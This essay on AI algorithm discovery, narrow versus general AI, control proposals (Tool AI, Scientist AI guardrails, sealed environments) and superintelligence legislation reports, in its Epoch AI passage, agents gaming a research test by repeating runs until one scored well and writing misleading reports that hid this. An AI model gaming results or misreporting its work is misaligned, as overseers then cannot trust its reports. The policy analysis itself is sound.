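- a specialised system like AlphaTensor, rebuilt with current chips and techniques
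- a conventional search, such as flip graphs
- a general model inside a search loop
- the same general model with only its ordinary tools

All four should have the same evaluator, allowed coefficients and budget, and equally skilled people preparing them. Each needs enough runs to compare averages as well as best results. Repeating the last two with a weaker and a stronger model would show how much the model contributes.

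Training makes specialised systems expensive, so they have to solve enough problems to recover that cost. Suppose a specialised system costs F to build and train and then s per problem, while an existing general model solves the same problems equally well for g each. Over n problems, the specialised system is cheaper if F + ns is less than ng. If g is larger than s, n must therefore be larger than F/(g − s). With invented figures of $100,000 for F, $10 for s and $510 for g, the specialised system pays off after 200 problems. If the general model is cheaper per problem, the specialised system never pays off.

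If the general model with ordinary tools matched the rebuilt specialised system at a similar cost, that would be strong evidence that general models have absorbed specialised discovery. If the specialised system did better only on large numbers of similar problems, people would still have a reason to build it for those. Conventional search might also outperform all the others on small matrices and short sorting routines, where it has done very well so far.

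## What the cases mean for keeping scientific capability apart from general capability

General models have taken over part of algorithm discovery, but people might still be able to get the discoveries without the general capability. They could try to separate the two in four places:

- in training, by building only a narrow model
- in the choice of model, by using a small or older general one
- in access, by selling discoveries and keeping the model private
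- in use, by letting the model work only on certain problems

All four approaches have worked to some extent. Narrow training separates the capabilities most completely but covers the fewest problems. The other three cover more, but each leaves someone with a general model.

### Narrow models and modest ones

AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaTensor-Quantum show that a system can be trained for scientific capability without gaining general capability. None of them can write an essay or plan a cyberattack, and users can't prompt them into it because they don't take prompts. A government that feared general AI could safely let anyone have AlphaTensor. Flip graphs are safer still, as is Ullrich and Hack's search for sorting routines, because neither contains a trained model.

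The drawback is that each narrow system needs its own game or graph and can find only what that encoding allows. The largest advance of 2026, the 9/4 exponent, came from leaving the framework that every search since the 1980s had used. With only narrow systems, people would still have most of the records for small matrices, but they would probably have had to find the 9/4 proof themselves.

Limited coverage matters less if one task is valuable enough. Predicting protein structures is such a task, so AlphaFold is a better argument for narrow scientific AI than AlphaTensor.

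A small or older general model can work on far more problems than a specialized system can. The open model gpt-oss-120b has matched or beaten several of AlphaEvolve's 2025 results. Anyone can already download it, so using it for discovery doesn't add to the general capability that already exists. For problems with a good evaluator, using such a model may be the most practical way to keep scientific capability apart from general capability.

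Relying on modest models has two weaknesses. First, stronger models still help on hard problems, and the discoveries about matrix multiplication and 3-SAT came from models that their developers have not released. Second, what counts as modest changes as the frontier advances. Gpt-oss-120b, modest by today's standards, is newer than Gemini 2.0, which was among Google's best models when AlphaEvolve used it. If all developers had stopped in 2023, the modest choice today would be something like StarCoder, the weaker of FunSearch's two models. Scientists who use modest models therefore still benefit when others advance the frontier.

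### Selling the discovery and keeping the model

Google has offered AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers since 9 July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that the customer supplies the starting program and the evaluator. A program on the customer's side requests candidate programs from Google, runs the evaluator on any computer the customer chooses and sends back the scores. Klarna evaluated nearly 6,000 candidates this way in one three-week project, about one every five minutes.

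AlphaEvolve's customers get algorithms, while Gemini stays on Google's machines. This does little to keep general capability from customers, because Google also sells access to Gemini. Google also provides an add-on for coding environments, including Anthropic's Claude Code, that lets a competitor's general agent run AlphaEvolve searches.

Gemini's general knowledge is also part of what customers pay for. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote a laboratory at Old Dominion University that used AlphaEvolve to model how death rates rise with age. The laboratory says AlphaEvolve rediscovered a published formula in about 500 evaluations "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The lack of prior knowledge is doubtful, because the formula dates from the 1990s and was probably in Gemini's training data.

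The start-up Hiverge sells algorithm discovery as its main business. Two of its founders, Alhussein Fawzi and Bernardino Romera-Paredes, led the work on AlphaTensor and FunSearch at DeepMind, and the third, Hamza Fawzi, is a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge. Dina (2026), in *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge*, reports that Hiverge's platform, the Hive, runs many AI agents in parallel to propose and test algorithms, then develop the best ones further. Customers define what counts as success and keep their intellectual property rights. Airbus has used the Hive to plan which images its observation satellites should take with as little movement as possible. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, was among the investors in the new round.

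Alhussein Fawzi told Dina that the greatest economic value lies in algorithms tailored to individual companies rather than in better general-purpose ones. If so, most of the market consists of problems that come up only once or a few times. Training a specialised system for each would rarely pay, so this business depends on models that can handle many kinds of problems. Customers' money helps pay for those models, even if the customers never see them.

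OpenAI separated access more strictly in October 2026, when it published hundreds of mathematical results but kept the model that found them private. Any mathematician can build on the 9/4 proof without access to the model. This protects against misuse by outsiders, but not against dangers from the model itself or from what the company does with it, such as building a more capable successor. OpenAI hopes to release the model, so the separation may be temporary.

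### Allowing only some problems

A provider could also restrict what its system works on. AlphaEvolve shows why this is attractive but difficult. Google has used it to correct errors in DNA sequencing and to speed up the training of Gemini. Both projects used the same kind of search and differed mainly in the starting program and the evaluator that people supplied. In principle, a provider could accept the DNA project and refuse the Gemini project.

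Many problems belong to both science and AI development. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to write faster routines for the graphics processors in its Frontier supercomputer, as a step towards better scientific software. Speeding up a language model involves much the same work, with the same concerns about memory and precision. Other customers on Google's list worked on AI directly. Klarna sped up model training, and a company called Pebble improved a program that predicts how fast graphics processors will run AI models.

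Google's service makes restrictions harder to enforce because the evaluator can stay on the customer's computers, while Google receives the starting program and a description of the problem. A customer could remove names that reveal the code's purpose and present a forbidden task as abstract optimisation. A stricter provider could run every evaluator itself and accept only those it has approved. That would suit a public institute with a few well-understood goals, but it would slow work on new problems. It would also help little with systems like OpenAI's, which don't seem to need a separate evaluator for each problem.

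### Proposals for science without a general agent

Several researchers have proposed ways to get the benefits of advanced AI without building an autonomous general agent, but they disagree about which property to leave out.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that AI becomes especially dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He recommends "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties and stays under human control. To prevent the combination, he proposes capping the training of any model at 10²⁷ operations and limiting how fast a system may run. He also proposes strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties, and lighter rules for everyone else.

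AlphaTensor clearly fits Aguirre's idea of a tool, because it is skilled at only one task. AlphaEvolve probably fits too. Gemini is general and capable, but inside the search loop it only writes code on request, and a fixed procedure determines what happens next. AgentDiscover comes closer to the combination Aguirre wants to avoid, because a general model directs the search. The move from fixed loops to agents in 2026 therefore went in the direction he warns against.

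This points to a weakness in the proposal, because a developer needs only a modest amount of code to add autonomy to a system that is already general and intelligent. Aguirre's limit on training partly addresses this by restricting how capable the model can be before anyone adds that code. Liability also gives companies a reason not to add it. Neither measure would do much about people who already have a capable open model and can stay anonymous.

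Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues focus on agency rather than generality. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data and assign each a probability. Another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, so that its answers reflect the uncertainty about which theory is right. A biologist could ask how likely a drug is to work or which experiment would best distinguish two theories, and people would then decide what to do.

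FunSearch gives this proposal some support. Its language model completed one function at a time and had no plan, no memory of the search and no way to act on the world, yet the system found a larger cap set. AlphaEvolve's model also mostly supplied suggestions. At least for problems with a good evaluator, a model can contribute to discoveries without pursuing goals of its own.

However, a Scientist AI would not separate scientific capability from general capability. Bengio and colleagues want it to understand the world broadly, including people, and someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. They suggest that the same system could also serve as a guardrail against this danger. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause serious harm, and a program would block the action if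 that probability were too high. The guardrail would protect only systems whose operators choose to install it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether anyone needs a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. One might design circuits, another might translate documents, and others would develop new services on request. Together they could do everything people want from a superintelligent agent, but none of them would need long-term goals of its own.

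AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud looks much like one of Drexler's services. A customer defines a task, the system works on it within a budget, and the customer gets a program to inspect. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius also quote the engineering director of the software company JetBrains, who stresses that engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. But Drexler expected services to grow out of many separate products, and in 2026 a few general models run a great variety of services. The same Gemini model may be running several that customers see as separate.

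Drexler could reply that what matters is how people organise the work. A company can use one model in a thousand sessions, each with a narrow task, limited information and no memory of the others. This keeps the sessions apart in practice, but the operator can give the same model a larger task at any time.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known argument that such arrangements won't last is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen argues that a company that lets its AI act directly will be faster and cheaper than one whose AI only gives advice, because a person has to read the advice and act on it. Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because an agent can choose which calculation to do next, which data to learn from and when to stop thinking about a problem, while a tool has to follow a procedure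 that people fixed in advance. The essay concludes that agents will be better even at the tasks for which people wanted tools.

Algorithm discovery provides good evidence for the second half. AlphaTensor was already an agent in Branwen's sense, since it learned by reinforcement learning and chose which lines of play to examine. Later, the coding agents in Vesper and AgentDiscover did better than fixed search loops on several problems, so researchers who compete for records have a reason to hand control to agents.

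But these agents did better mostly because they could run code, test their ideas and decide what to try next, and they didn't need to send emails or spend money to do so. Branwen's essay distinguishes actions inside a computation, such as choosing what to calculate, from actions in the outside world, and much of its argument about intelligence concerns the first kind. AlphaTensor, for example, made its own choices throughout a game but could never act outside it. A laboratory could likewise run a general agent in a sealed environment with no internet access and let only finished algorithms out.

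A sealed environment is a less stable safeguard than a narrow system. Web access can be useful for research, which gives people a reason to open the environment, and AgentDiscover could search the web on some problems. Sealing the environment also leaves the agent just as capable, so safety depends on keeping it sealed. A narrow system like AlphaTensor would remain harmless even if someone copied it onto an open network.

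Companies prefer agents under present rules, as Branwen argues, but Aguirre's proposals would make the most autonomous general systems cost more or ban them. This could work in a country that enforces such rules, and perhaps internationally if the main AI powers agree. Without an agreement, countries and companies that stick to tools risk falling behind the others. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that some people in the technology industry make this objection to a mandatory pause that applied only in the United States.

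### When the discovery makes AI cheaper

Even a narrow system that cannot write a sentence can advance general AI if it discovers an algorithm that makes training cheaper. Most of the arithmetic in training a large model is matrix multiplication. Suppose these multiplications take up 60 percent of the training time and a narrow system finds a way to do them 1.2 times as fast. The total time then falls to 0.4 + 0.6/1.2, or 90 percent of what it was, so the same budget buys about 11 percent more training.

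This is a problem for differential technological development, because here the same discovery can speed up both beneficial and dangerous technologies. Keeping scientific systems separate from general ones does not control which technologies their discoveries speed up. Drexler expected AI services to improve AI technology itself, without an agent that rewrites its own code, and considered this safer than a self-improving agent. He may well be right about that, but these services would still make general AI arrive sooner.

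So far, the specialised systems seem to have had little effect of this kind. The new matrix multiplication methods with the best exponents are useless at practical sizes. AlphaTensor's faster routines were for one matrix size on chips that are now old, and DeepMind did not report using them to train large models. Even AlphaEvolve, which runs on a general model, cut Gemini's training time by just 1 percent.

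People have found larger savings. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks at a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024, researchers introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's numbers during training, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, or 21 percent. The same source reports that the experts who had set the AlphaFold routine as a task considered TTT-Discover's version legitimate and similar in strategy to the best human ones, but better executed. Both examples fit the view that AI is good at refining a component, while people still have more of the deeper ideas about training.

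Epoch AI tested this directly in October 2026 by asking AI agents to invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. To beat a strong existing method, they had to find ideas, write the code, run experiments and analyse the results.

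Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of it on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from repeating almost identical runs until one happened to score well. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, the figure fell to 15 percent, which the agent seemed to have achieved by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

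Both models' write-ups were misleading. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. A company that used such agents would have to check each result by hand, so the agents would save less time.

The models had trouble carrying out a research idea well, as well as coming up with one. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included descriptions of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it fell short of the original result.

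This is important evidence that success in algorithm discovery doesn't yet extend to AI research as a whole. But it comes from one task, judged against one human method, and Owen and Bye point out that models have been improving exceptionally fast.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), published on 2 December, presents a broader test of 45 AI research tasks, which about 60 researchers contributed to the company Scale AI. Each agent starts with a working baseline, and its score is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that it closes. If the baseline solves 11 percent of problems and the agent reaches 74 percent, it has closed 63 of the remaining 89 points and scores 71 percent. The agent can't see the final test, which makes the test harder to exploit.

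The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7 percent. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about a month earlier, averaged 24.9 percent. On tasks about pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2 percent. The agents made more progress on infrastructure and on the later stages of training. These percentages probably understate what the agents can do, because the maximum score is sometimes unattainable and each attempt was limited to 12 hours on an Nvidia H100, which is very little for pre-training.

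The models did better in areas that resemble AlphaEvolve's work, where someone has already chosen the component to improve and a test gives quick feedback. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that progress on such narrow, easily checked tasks is weak evidence of progress on open-ended research. But gains on narrow tasks can accumulate. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of that acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Later in November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that these capabilities are becoming harder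 to measure.

Epoch AI's result and METR's estimate are compatible, because an agent that can't invent a training method alone can still write code and speed up experiments for people who can. Algorithm discovery therefore already adds to general capability, but most of that gain now comes from general models. A specialised system for something like DNA analysis would add much less, as long as its developers did not use it to improve the components of AI.

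### Where legal definitions would draw the line

Anyone who wants to ban dangerous general AI and permit useful narrow AI has to define the difference. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not passed. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to do this, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under the bill, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

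AlphaTensor falls outside the definition of superintelligence, which requires a broad range, because it exceeds human performance at only one kind of task and nobody could easily modify it to do many others. AlphaEvolve is harder to classify. Its search loop has no intelligence of its own, so its capability depends on the model inside it. That model, Gemini 2.0, fell short of people in many areas, but a user could replace it with a much stronger one by changing a few lines of code. A court would have to decide whether that means AlphaEvolve can "easily be modified", or whether only the new model is the superintelligence.

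The sponsors' wording would also ban a system that only equals people across many domains, although Roll Call describes the ban as covering AI that "exceeds" human cognition. Current general models already come close to equaling people on many written tasks.

The bill also bans any system, however narrow, that has even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic" from a list of six. The first, as quoted in Reason, is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. AlphaTensor probably would not be banned, because its effect on AI research was small. A successor that halved the cost of training would greatly accelerate AI research and so could be illegal, even if it could only multiply matrices.

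AlphaEvolve has already automated some of the work of speeding up Gemini's training. Reason argues that the word "automate" has no qualifier and that current models would be illegal under the sponsors' own description of them. The phrase could also mean the whole process of AI research, which Epoch AI's test suggests the models it examined could not automate. Whether Google could legally run AlphaEvolve depends on which reading applies. Another characteristic is a system's ability to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call. AlphaEvolve can rewrite the advice in its own prompts, which might count.

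Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But the sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for narrow or scientific AI. Another bill against superintelligence is before the UK parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, but bills of this type rarely become law.

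*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would restrict AI mainly by the amount of computation used in training. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². An international body could exempt specific uses that it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train.

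By a rough calculation, DeepMind could train AlphaTensor under supervision and would need no exception. AlphaTensor trained for a week, or about 600,000 seconds, on 64 TPU cores, while 1,600 further processes played games. If each process had its own core and every core performed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total would be about 10²³ operations. Gemini is almost certainly far above the limit, and some models that now count as small are also above it. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. StarCoder, with 15 billion parameters and one trillion tokens, took only about 9 × 10²².

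| Rule | AlphaTensor | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| US bill: human level or better across a broad range | Allowed | Depends on the model inside |
| US bill: able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Probably allowed | Disputed |
| Draft treaty: at most 10²⁴ training operations | Allowed with monitoring | No new Gemini-sized model, but possible with one like StarCoder |
| Draft treaty: no research that makes AI cheaper to train | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem |

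A limit on computing power is easier to check than a list of abilities, and it happens to separate AlphaTensor from Gemini. But it measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do. A very large model trained only on protein data would need an exception, and better algorithms can make models below the limit more capable over time. Scher and colleagues therefore also need the restriction on research, which brings back the problem of overlapping uses. A faster practical way to multiply matrices would be a mathematical result that also made AI cheaper to train, so officials would have to decide whether mathematicians may look for it.
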